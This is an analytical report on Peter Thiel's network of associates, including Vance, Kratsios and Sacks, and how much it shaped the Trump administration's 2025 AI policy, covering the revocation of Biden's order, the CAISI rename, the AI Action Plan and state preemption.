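# Peter Thiel's network and its influence on the Trump administration's AI policy

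## Thiel and his associates in the two Trump administrations

Peter Thiel is an American technology investor. He co-founded the online payment company PayPal in 1998 and the data-analysis company Palantir in 2003, made the first outside investment in Facebook, and started the venture capital firm Founders Fund, which has backed several start-ups that sell to the Pentagon. In 2016 he was one of very few prominent people in Silicon Valley to support Donald Trump for president. Thiel's network consists of people who worked for him, founded companies with him, wrote with him, or received money from him. Several of them have since held federal posts that shape policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The three most important are Vice President JD Vance; Michael Kratsios, who has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since 2025; and David Sacks, who coordinated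 AI policy at the White House until March 2026 under the informal title of AI czar.

How much of the administration's AI policy can be attributed to Thiel depends on whether influence means placement, persuasion or direction. Placement is helping someone into office. For example, Thiel lobbied to get the essayist Michael Anton onto the staff of the National Security Council in 2017, and Anton got the job. Persuasion is shaping what an official believes. Vance has called a talk by Thiel "the most significant moment" of his years at Yale Law School. Direction is asking for a particular decision and getting it, as when a donor asks the president to scrap a rule and he does.

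An official who got a job through Thiel may ignore his views, and one who shares his views may have held them all along. Thiel's role in placing officials is also easier to document than any direction he gives them, because placement leaves records such as donations, job histories and transition lists, while direction would mostly happen in private conversation.

### JD Vance

Vance heard Thiel speak at Yale in 2011 about technological stagnation and elites competing for a shrinking number of prestigious jobs, and later emailed him about openings in Silicon Valley. *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance*, a Washington Post report by Dwoskin and Zakrzewski based on 17 interviews, describes how an associate of Thiel then helped Vance get a job at a biotechnology company. Vance later pitched that company to Mithril Capital, one of Thiel's investment firms, which declined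 to invest but hired Vance in 2016.

Vance stayed at Mithril for about a year, and his former colleagues disagree about how much he did there. *Peter Thiel gave J.D. Vance his start in venture capital* (Webster, 2024) reports that one told the Wall Street Journal he never saw Vance in the office. Another, the former managing director Crystal McKellar, called Vance "a great VC". In spring 2017 Vance left for Revolution, the investment firm of the AOL co-founder Steve Case. Two years later, he and a Mithril colleague, Colin Greenspon, started their own fund in Ohio, Narya. Fortune (2024) reported that it raised over $93 million from Thiel, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. Thiel put up at least 15 percent of the capital, which would be about $14 million of that total. Vance told potential backers at the time that AI was overhyped.

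Thiel's political help for Vance was larger. In February 2021 he took Vance to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, where Vance met Trump for the first time. Vance had once described Trump in a private message as "an American Hitler". Thiel then gave $15 million to Protect Ohio Values, a super PAC backing Vance's 2022 Senate run (super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with the candidate). Politico called the donation the largest anyone had given for a single Senate race. CBS News' *The billionaire who fueled JD Vance's rapid rise* reports at least $200,000 more that Thiel steered through a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. About $3.5 million of Thiel's money arrived after Trump endorsed Vance in April 2022, and a person close to the campaign told reporters that Thiel had spoken to Trump several times during the race, according to the NZ Herald.

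Thiel gave Vance a job, capital, an introduction and campaign money, which is placement in its plainest form. There is also some evidence of persuasion. Dwoskin and Zakrzewski attribute Vance's conversion from critic to supporter of Trump to years of conversations with Thiel, his employee Blake Masters and others, but that conversion had nothing to do with AI.

Many more people joined Thiel in backing Vance in 2024, when Trump was choosing a running mate. Thiel, Sacks and Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir, all called Trump repeatedly to press for Vance. The New York Times' *How a Network of Tech Billionaires Helped J.D. Vance Leap Into Power* describes a $300,000-a-person dinner at Sacks's San Francisco house that June, where Trump polled the table. Sacks, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya and others told him to pick Vance, even though a rival for the job, Governor Doug Burgum of North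 Dakota, was present. The New Republic's *How Tucker Carlson and Elon Musk Secretly Lobbied Trump on J.D. Vance*, citing Axios, reports that Musk and the broadcaster Carlson lobbied for him too. Sacks later played down his own part, calling himself "one of a thousand people" who had offered Trump an opinion. He had a reason to be modest, but many people did lobby Trump for Vance. Sacks promoted Vance's noninterventionist foreign policy and Carlson his loyalty; none of the arguments that reporters recovered were about technology. Thiel did a great deal to make Vance a senator, but his share in making him vice president is much harder to measure.

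### Michael Kratsios

Kratsios has the closest working tie to Thiel of anyone who makes AI policy. He joined Thiel's firms in 2010, two years after graduating from Princeton, and stayed until 2017. *Michael Kratsios Nomination to Direct OSTP Sent to US Senate* (Braswell, 2025) lists his jobs there as chief financial officer and chief compliance officer of Clarium Capital, Thiel's hedge fund, and finally chief of staff at Thiel Capital, where he worked closely with Thiel.

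Michael Kratsios entered the White House as deputy chief technology officer on 21 February 2017, while Thiel was still helping to staff the new administration. His financial disclosure, reproduced in ProPublica's *Michael John Kotsakas Kratsios*, shows that under a 2013 agreement Thiel Capital owed him a bonus based on the firm's results through the end of 2017. He therefore had a financial stake in the firm's performance during his first ten months in government. The filing does not connect the bonus with anything he did in office.

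Michael Kratsios became US chief technology officer in 2019 and led work on the American AI Initiative, an executive order meant to keep the country ahead in AI. In 2020 he ran research and engineering at the Pentagon as acting under secretary. From 2021 he was a managing director at Scale AI, a data company that Founders Fund had backed. Trump announced him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in December 2024 and sent the nomination to the Senate in January 2025.

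Thiel's influence is easier to see in Michael Kratsios's 2017 appointment than in his 2025 one. Science policy experts attributed the 2025 choice to his wide experience in technology policy, according to The New York Times' *Why Trump Picked a Science Adviser Who Isn't a Scientist*. As a former chief technology officer with Pentagon experience, he was a plausible candidate whether or not Thiel recommended him. But he gained that experience through his first government job, which he took straight from Thiel's office.

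### David Sacks and the wider circle

Sacks is closer to a peer of Thiel than a protégé. At Stanford he succeeded Thiel as editor of the Stanford Review, the conservative student paper Thiel had co-founded, and in 1995 the two published *The Diversity Myth*, a polemic against campus multiculturalism. Thiel then hired him at PayPal, where Sacks became chief operating officer. Sacks later founded the workplace network Yammer and the venture firm Craft Ventures, and became a co-host of *All-In*, a podcast on which Trump appeared during the 2024 campaign. By the time Trump named him AI and crypto czar that December, Sacks had his own money and his own access to Trump. *How Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies* (Mathews, 2024) describes the two men's shared past but does not report that Thiel requested anything on Sacks's behalf. Thiel did introduce Sacks to Vance.

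Some counts of the network go well beyond these three people. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel's network is quietly shaping Trump's government* found more than a dozen people in the second administration, but that total combines current and former employees of Thiel's companies with people who helped manage his fortune and people who benefited from his investments or his charity. Fortune's *Peter Thiel*, an entry in the magazine's 2025 list, gives a similar number. The following people held or were offered posts that involved technology.

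| Person | Post in the second administration | Tie to Thiel | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Barbaccia | Federal chief information officer | Worked at Palantir | Oversees information technology across agencies, including their use of AI |
| Elon Musk | Head of the Department of Government Efficiency, until 2025 | PayPal colleague; Founders Fund invested in several of his companies | Owns an AI company; his office's task was cutting agencies |
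| Jacob Helberg | Senior economic and trade official | Adviser to Palantir; husband of a former PayPal executive | Trade policy reaches the chips that AI runs on |
| Jim O'Neill | Deputy health secretary, then nominee to direct the National Science Foundation | Ran Thiel's foundation; executive at his funds | The foundation pays for academic research, including computer science |

O'Neill has the strongest tie to Thiel in the table. He spent more than a decade in leadership roles at firms Thiel led, according to Salon's *Trump's pick for science director*. Helberg's tie is looser and partly personal. He advised a company that Thiel co-founded, and his husband is the investor Keith Rabois, as Mascarenhas notes in *The Tech Insiders Who Could Join Trump's Orbit*. Rabois is a former PayPal executive whom Thiel and Sacks wrote about approvingly in *The Diversity Myth*, according to The New York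 Review of Books.

Other people who recur in these lists have no bearing on AI. Ken Howery, who worked with Thiel at PayPal and started Founders Fund with him, was ambassador to Sweden in the first term, and Trump nominated him as ambassador to Denmark in the second. Mark Woolway, another early PayPal employee, helped with the Treasury transition in 2016. Masters lost his Senate race in Arizona in 2022. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Thiel invites guilt by association, in which "Thiel-backed" sounds sinister however little money he gave. That complaint applies to many of the people on these lists, but hardly to Kratsios or Vance.

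### What Thiel could and could not obtain in the first term

Thiel had an official role in filling posts only in the months after the 2016 election. He had given $1.25 million to Trump's campaign and allied groups within days of the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape. On 11 November, three days after the vote, Fortune (2016) reported that he was joining the transition team. He sat on its executive committee and worked from an office in Trump Tower with four to six aides. The Independent, citing Politico, reported that his employees had begun calling him "the shadow president".

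The most generous estimate of Thiel's influence came from Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist. He told Ciralsky (2017), in *Frenemy of the State*, that only Jared Kushner, Michael Flynn, Reince Priebus and Bannon himself had mattered more to the transition, and that Thiel's portfolio covered a quarter or more of the issues before it. Bannon was promoting an ally, but some of the placements are documented, and one senior official called the group "Peter's embeds". Besides Kratsios and Anton, Kevin Harrington moved from Thiel's hedge fund to run strategic planning at the National Security Council, a job for which he had a "conspicuous lack of foreign policy experience", according to Just Security's *Disrupting the White House*. Palantir's chief lobbyist, Justin Mikolay, became a special assistant to the defense secretary.

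Recruiting was hard from the start. According to Dwoskin's *Thiel builds brain trust of Silicon Valley insiders to help Trump*, Thiel carried an iPad with an editable list of candidates and asked those he approached to add names. Some refused outright, fearing that an association with Trump would hurt them socially and in business. Max Levchin, a PayPal co-founder and outspoken critic of Trump, offered ideas and suggested names but did not want a job.

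Thiel found it even harder to get willing candidates past Trump. His first choice to run the Food and Drug Administration was Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who had suggested that a database of ratings by doctors and patients would serve people better than the agency does. O'Neill was also mentioned for the post, but neither man got it. Thiel proposed the physicist William Happer, a climate change sceptic, as White House science adviser and director of OSTP, the job Kratsios took eight years later. He also arranged for Trump to meet David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist, about the job, and he and Bannon sat in on the meeting on 16 January 2017. When Grant asked Gelernter a month later, in *David Gelernter, Possible Science Advisor to the President*, whether he would take the job, he answered "Absolutely" but said he had heard nothing since the day of the meeting. He did not get a post.

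According to The New York Review of Books' summary of Max Chafkin's biography *The Contrarian*, Thiel proposed about 150 people for jobs in the administration and only a dozen were chosen, a success rate of 8 percent. No independent count confirms the figure, but other reporting is consistent with it. A White House official close to Thiel told Ciralsky in 2017 that Thiel's candidates were "stuck in limbo" or losing out to lobbyists and people with financial connections, and an adviser on appointments was baffled that Thiel's team brought a single name for each job instead of a shortlist. The reviewer distrusts Chafkin's judgement of Thiel's influence and gives good examples of him exaggerating it, but that bias would favour a higher number, which makes the low one easier to believe. Bannon explained the rejections by saying that "Trump turned out not to be a revolutionary". He had also told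 Ciralsky that some of the candidates were perhaps too disruptive.

There is even less evidence from these years that Thiel directed policy. Bannon said that Thiel had a working group on an Obama directive that the White House was thinking of discarding, which was meant to protect civil liberties in electronic surveillance. He described the subject as one of Thiel's "babies". Ciralsky, who reports the effort, does not mention any result. According to one official, talks about making Thiel chair of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board were in limbo by August 2017.

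### Disappointment and the 2024 abstention

Thiel judged the first term a failure. In 2023 he told The Atlantic, "They couldn't get the most basic pieces of the government to work." He also called the presidency "more dangerous than I thought". The Daily Beast's *Peter Thiel* excerpted the interview. He appears to have given nothing to Trump's 2020 campaign. In 2022 he made $35.4 million in federal contributions, most of it for Vance and Masters, and then stopped donating. Trump called him in April 2023 to ask for $10 million, and Thiel refused.

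That August, Thiel told Mathews (2023), in *Peter Thiel explains his decision not to fund any presidential candidates*, that an extra $1 million or $10 million "does not make any difference" in a presidential race. He also doubted that the election would address decades of technological and economic stagnation, which he considers the main issue. Earlier that year, a source had told Reuters that Thiel disliked the Republican Party's focus on cultural issues such as abortion. Thiel said he would still vote for the Republican.

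Thiel kept his pledge not to donate, but it covered only money, and he was among those who called Trump about Vance in the summer of 2024. By February 2026 he was donating again, giving $1.5 million to the conservative group Club for Growth Action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Billionaires Thiel and Uihlein Pump Millions Into Republican PAC* (2026).

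## The turn from AI safety to acceleration in 2025

When Trump returned to office, federal AI policy was based mainly on an executive order that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Trump revoked it on his first day. His administration took the rest of the year to replace it and kept more of Biden's policy than its public statements suggested.

### What Biden required of AI developers

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers and much else, but the main duties for AI developers were in section 4.2. In that section, Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence, to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts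 make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

Companies had to tell the government about their plans to train such models and how they protected the training from attackers. They had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could copy itself, influence events, find and exploit software flaws, or help people acquire biological weapons.

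Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second had to report their location and power. Such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full capacity. A company had to report a bad test result, but section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop the company from releasing the model.

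The Commerce Department also had an AI Safety Institute, housed in NIST, which studied the risks of AI systems and gave guidance on reducing them. Biden later directed the department to have the institute lead voluntary pre-release safety tests of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*.

### The two January orders

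Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for its reporting duties. The order was item (ggg) in a long list of Biden measures that he rescinded that day, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump later called the order an "attempt to paralyze this industry", which is strong wording for a reporting requirement. The administration's AI Action Plan used more careful wording that summer, complaining that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

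Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a short order of his own, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made it national policy to strengthen America's global dominance in AI and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. He also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

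The text in the Federal Register (2025) gave both jobs to the president's assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. Sacks was the AI and crypto adviser, and Kratsios became the science and technology assistant after the Senate confirmed him, so two former associates of Thiel had formal charge of the new policy within months. However, executive orders do not name their drafters, and Trump signed both orders while Kratsios was awaiting confirmation.

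### Vance's case against precaution

Vance gave the fullest public defence of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): American AI should remain the world's standard; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI must be free of ideological bias and censorship; and it should create jobs for American workers.

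Vance argued that the United States leads in AI because it has let innovators experiment, and that heavy rules hurt small firms most. He said the European Union's data protection law burdened small firms with endless compliance costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some companies blocked European users. He also thought that fear of AI distracted governments from the industry's lack of reliable electricity and advanced chips. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

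He then questioned the motives of those who wanted regulation, saying that the loudest demands for it very often came from "people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market". When a massive company asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This fits his point about compliance costs, because a large company may gain from an expensive rule that it can absorb but that would ruin a start-up.

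Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously, replied from the airport in Paris in *Emergency blog post*. He agreed that governments should be wary of industry capturing its regulators. But he pointed out that many people outside the large companies also expected serious risks soon, and that a new international report on those risks seemed well protected from industry influence. He added that company leaders and staff kept warning of catastrophe even though they had little incentive to do so under the Trump administration.

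Brundage's reply is good evidence that the warnings are not simply a commercial tactic. Whether a particular safety rule would favour large companies still depends on what it costs and whom it covers. Vance himself left some room for such rules, saying that his approach did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted this line with approval. Brundage inferred that Vance might accept light regulation aimed at the most extreme risks, and welcomed his promise to protect American AI and chips from theft. But he warned that the government had no plan for making AI assist workers instead of replacing them.

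The speech changed no American law. But the United States refused to sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 nations signed, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

### A new name for the AI Safety Institute

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and presented the change as freeing innovators. He said he made the decision at Trump's direction and did not mention Kratsios or Sacks.

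CAISI stayed inside NIST, and its work changed less than its name. It was to make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for dangers to national security, much as Biden had wanted the institute to do. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Self-replication, which was on Biden's list of tests to report, was not among Lutnick's examples. CAISI was also to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a task that would have been strange for the old institute.

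Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks supports the advocacy group's view, at least on testing. But Carvao better explains why the administration wanted the testing, since Lutnick described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government.

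### The AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had ordered in January came out on 23 July. Its three named authors were Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also serving as national security adviser. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan at OSTP, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that thousands of people and groups sent in comments. Agencies across the government also commented on the drafts, which Ball thought made the plan much stronger. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Ball as the main staff drafter.

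The *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) has three parts, the first titled "Accelerate AI Innovation", and much of the plan is accelerationist in the sense that it supports developing AI quickly with few rules. It directs agencies to find and remove regulations that needlessly hinder AI. It calls for faster environmental permits for data centres and a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, in case they burdened AI innovation. It also directs NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks, and federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

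The same plan contains a good deal of safety policy, often under the heading of security. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes the systems hard to trust where lives are at stake. It proposes a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control of AI systems, and resistance to hostile inputs. It calls for CAISI to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers so that such tests stay up to date. It also proposes plans to respond to AI failures and a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share warnings about AI threats.

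On biosecurity, the Action Plan would require institutions with federal research money to order synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and it called for the government to enforce this instead of relying on the institutions' word. Cooperation by AI developers, however, would be voluntary. Biden had compelled them to report their test results, while the plan proposed testing "in partnership with frontier AI developers".

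Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed the section on testing frontier models first among the parts he welcomed, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Raj Korpan, a contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, saw a "troubling shift away from safe, accountable AI". He also noted that the plan relied heavily on the National Science Foundation, which the administration was gutting. That objection is serious even for the parts safety advocates liked, because the foundation was one of DARPA's partners in the proposed interpretability programme.

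### Congress, the states and the December order

Three weeks before the plan appeared, the administration suffered its worst defeat of the year over preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had suggested a moratorium on state AI regulation at a hearing in May. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws was slowing American companies in competing with China, according to the Daily Herald.

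Congress first considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, as WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* explains. Lawmakers then turned the ban into a condition for federal money, such as broadband subsidies. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. So did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement issued on behalf of its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for laws on matters such as child safety. She then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the provision.

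On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for their amendment to remove the moratorium. Nearly 100 state AI laws remained in force, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Kratsios and Sacks had backed the moratorium, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The companies' position is in some tension with Vance's warning in Paris, because two of the largest incumbents were seeking protection from regulation with the support of White House officials.

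The Action Plan was softer. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. Trump returned to the harder line on 11 December with an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, according to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Seeking a National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The order also provided for a review of state laws and for limits on broadband money for states that did not comply, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

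An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so these measures put pressure on states through lawsuits and grants. Trump still needed Congress to preempt state laws outright, and he told Sacks and Kratsios to prepare a legislative proposal together. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the proposal was not to preempt state laws on child safety, most data centre matters and states' own use of AI.

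### The separate parts of Kratsios, Sacks and Krishnan

Kratsios and Sacks shared responsibility for the Action Plan and the defeat in the Senate, but they had different jobs. Kratsios ran an office with its own staff, where Ball drafted the plan. The plan assigned that office much of the follow-up work, such as asking businesses which federal rules held back AI and working with the Commerce Department on ways to verify the location of advanced chips. Sacks was an adviser without an agency. He was the policy's best-known advocate outside the White House, helped by his podcast *All-In*, which co-hosted the event where the administration launched the plan.

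Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that competes with Thiel's Founders Fund. Trump named him senior White House policy adviser on AI in December 2024, to work closely with Sacks. He is not one of the plan's three named authors, and the January order assigned its tasks to the posts held by Sacks and Kratsios, not to his. He may well have shaped drafts and decisions, but his professional background ties him to a different group of investors than Thiel's.

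Kratsios was the only one of the three who had worked on Trump's first-term order, the American AI Initiative, which Trump signed on 11 February 2019. It directed agencies to give priority to AI research, share federal data and computing power with researchers, train workers, reduce barriers to the use of AI, and protect privacy and civil liberties. It placed no reporting duties on developers. Congress followed with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

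The 2025 policy returned to the light regulation of companies that Trump and Kratsios had adopted six years earlier, before Biden's order. The attack on state laws and the campaign against ideological bias were new. The second Trump administration also kept Biden's commitment to test frontier models for their usefulness in making weapons, which the first Trump administration had not made.

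## The case for Thiel's influence and the rival explanations

Several journalists and campaigners see Thiel's influence behind the 2025 policy. They argue that his associates held the key posts, that their views match his, and that his companies and investments stood to gain. All three claims are at least partly true. But they could be true even if Thiel had no effect on the policy, and other explanations fit much of the same evidence.

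### Personnel

Mathews (2025) wrote in *Peter Thiel's protégés* that Thiel was not a visible part of the second administration but that "his fingerprints are everywhere". She argued that he had stepped back as a donor but had connections, which might be better, since the administration was being staffed by "the network he has assembled over his career". Fortune went further in its 2025 list entry on Thiel, saying there was little question that his worldview "has filtered through the federal government". Bloomberg noted that Thiel had no formal role. It also quoted the historian Quinn Slobodian, who called the current links between industry and government "unprecedented in the modern era" and saw an ambition to renovate the government from the bottom up.

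The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that tracks corporate influence on the executive branch, is blunter. Its *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) calls Kratsios "a Peter Thiel acolyte" and says the same of Vance.

The claim about personnel is sound for Kratsios and Vance but weaker for Sacks, who had his own money and access. It is weakest for Musk, who appears in most counts of the network but was Trump's top donor in 2024 and did not need Thiel to get access to Trump.

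The campaigners' tracker also counts against a large role for Thiel. It profiles seven people whom the group holds responsible for Trump's AI policy: Sacks, Kratsios, Musk, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Altman's lobbyist Chris Lehane, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Thiel appears only as Kratsios's former employer. The group profiles Thiel elsewhere as one of the oligarchs around Trump, so it would probably have profiled him here too if it had evidence that he shaped AI policy himself.

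It is also unclear whether the official closest to Thiel had the most influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Sacks and Krishnan as key architects of the AI agenda, and Fortune (2025) credited both with the Action Plan when it came out. Krishnan came from Andreessen's firm, not Thiel's. Job titles can also be a poor guide to who leads on AI. In 2026 Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, became the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the White House, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

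### Thiel's stated views on AI regulation

Most opponents of AI regulation say that it is costly or premature, but Thiel objects because he thinks fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government. He identifies that government's ruler with the Antichrist, the deceiver who, in Christian tradition, takes power before the end of the world.

Thiel set out the core of the argument in a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change are dangers that cross borders, so people look for an international authority to deal with them. Thiel called "one-world governance" the default political solution to such risks. His friend and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale quotes the passage with approval in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Anyone who wanted that much power would have a motive to keep people afraid. Thiel said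 the Antichrist would take over the world by talking "nonstop" about Armageddon and existential risk. The Nerd Reich's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* quotes that line with scorn. The argument also works if the dangers are real, since a real danger would serve such a ruler even better.

Thiel developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, which became national news when the Washington Post reported on leaked audio. He repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026 and has co-written two essays on the subject for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the second essay, in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe portray the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who promises peace and safety and harmonises regulation across the world. They borrow the figure from a 1900 story by the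 Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. Thiel calls campaigners such as Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires" of the Antichrist. He means that they sincerely want to prevent disaster but are unwittingly building the treaties and institutions a tyrant would need.

His other recent remarks are less theological. The title of The Spectator's interview with him, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), is his own remark, a surprising one given his reputation as an AI enthusiast. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) reports that he said at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026 that Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for AI regulation. This is the more familiar argument that restraint in the West helps its main rival.

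The Antichrist theory supports only some of what the administration did. It gives a reason to reject global treaties and international moratoriums on AI, and the United States did refuse to sign the joint statement in Paris. It gives much less reason to oppose a purely American law, and almost none to oppose state laws, which are far from world government. Yet overriding state laws was the administration's biggest fight over AI in Congress in 2025. Thiel's general dislike of regulation could explain more of the administration's policy, and Mathews reported in December 2024 that Thiel had already warned against regulating AI. But much of the Republican Party shares that dislike.

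### Vance, Sacks and Kratsios compared with Thiel

Kratsios comes closest to Thiel's position. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* says he has complained about international efforts to govern AI, and Thiel fears such efforts. But Kratsios favoured light regulation years before Thiel gave his lectures. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) says that in Trump's first term, Kratsios promoted a "light-touch" approach to avoid rules that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He had worked for Thiel before joining that administration, so Thiel may have persuaded him in private, but he may also have reached the same view on his own.

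Kratsios's public reasons were economic and not always libertarian. In 2018, as Trump's top technology adviser, he told company leaders that AI would inevitably displace some jobs and that "we can't sit idle" hoping the market would sort it out.

Sacks shares Thiel's suspicion of people who warn of catastrophe. Platformer quotes him on a "doomer industrial complex" and on a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He was accusing companies of cynically using fear to bend regulation to their own advantage. Thiel mostly accuses campaigners of naivety, and he fears tyranny rather than a cartel. Sacks was AI czar while Thiel was giving his interviews and lectures, so the timing does not show who influenced whom.

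The order of events is clearer for Vance. According to Fortune (2024), he told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that he was worried about "preemptive overregulation attempts" that would entrench the existing technology giants. He made the same case in Paris seven months later. He made both statements before the Douthat interview, and neither included Thiel's argument about world government.

Vance's worry about incumbents is also unlikely to have come from Thiel. In his 2014 essay "Competition Is for Losers", Thiel argued that "creative" monopolies benefit society as well as their owners, according to the Revolving Door Project's profile of him. The two views are compatible, because Thiel was praising firms that outperform their rivals and Vance was criticising firms that use rules to protect themselves. But concern for start-ups was the main theme of a different investor, Andreessen.

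All four men oppose heavy regulation of AI and distrust those who call for it, but they give different reasons. Thiel may have shaped his associates' general outlook, and Vance's account of the Yale talk suggests that he shaped Vance's. The men may also have become associates because they already shared views. Sacks wrote for Thiel's student paper before either man had a company or could offer the other a job.

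### Interests

Thiel had something to gain. Founders Fund has backed SpaceX, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, and Mathews wrote after the 2024 election that Thiel's investments in companies that work closely with the government were "likely to benefit". Lichtenberg, who counts dozens of AI companies among Thiel's early investments, calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio". He does not think this makes the theology insincere, and Thiel has long been interested in such questions.

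Thiel's financial interest is clearer in government contracts than in AI regulation. For example, Clark Minor worked at Palantir for almost 13 years before becoming chief information officer of the health department, which has contracts with Palantir, according to the Revolving Door Project. That is a reasonable concern about what the government buys. The duties that Trump revoked in January 2025, however, applied to developers of the very largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters. Palantir mainly sells data analysis software, so it had little to gain directly from the revocation, though some of Thiel's other investments may have benefited.

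Many other people gained as well. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, has also invested in Anduril, according to the Revolving Door Project's profile of Sacks. He therefore had his own reasons to welcome the policy. Andreessen's firm has invested in more than 142 AI companies. With so many beneficiaries, gaining from the 2025 policy is not proof of having caused it.

### The Republican platform

In December 2023, about a month after Biden signed his AI order, Trump told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one". The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reports that he was complaining at the time about alleged government censorship. Thiel had refused to give Trump $10 million that year, so he is an unlikely source of the idea.

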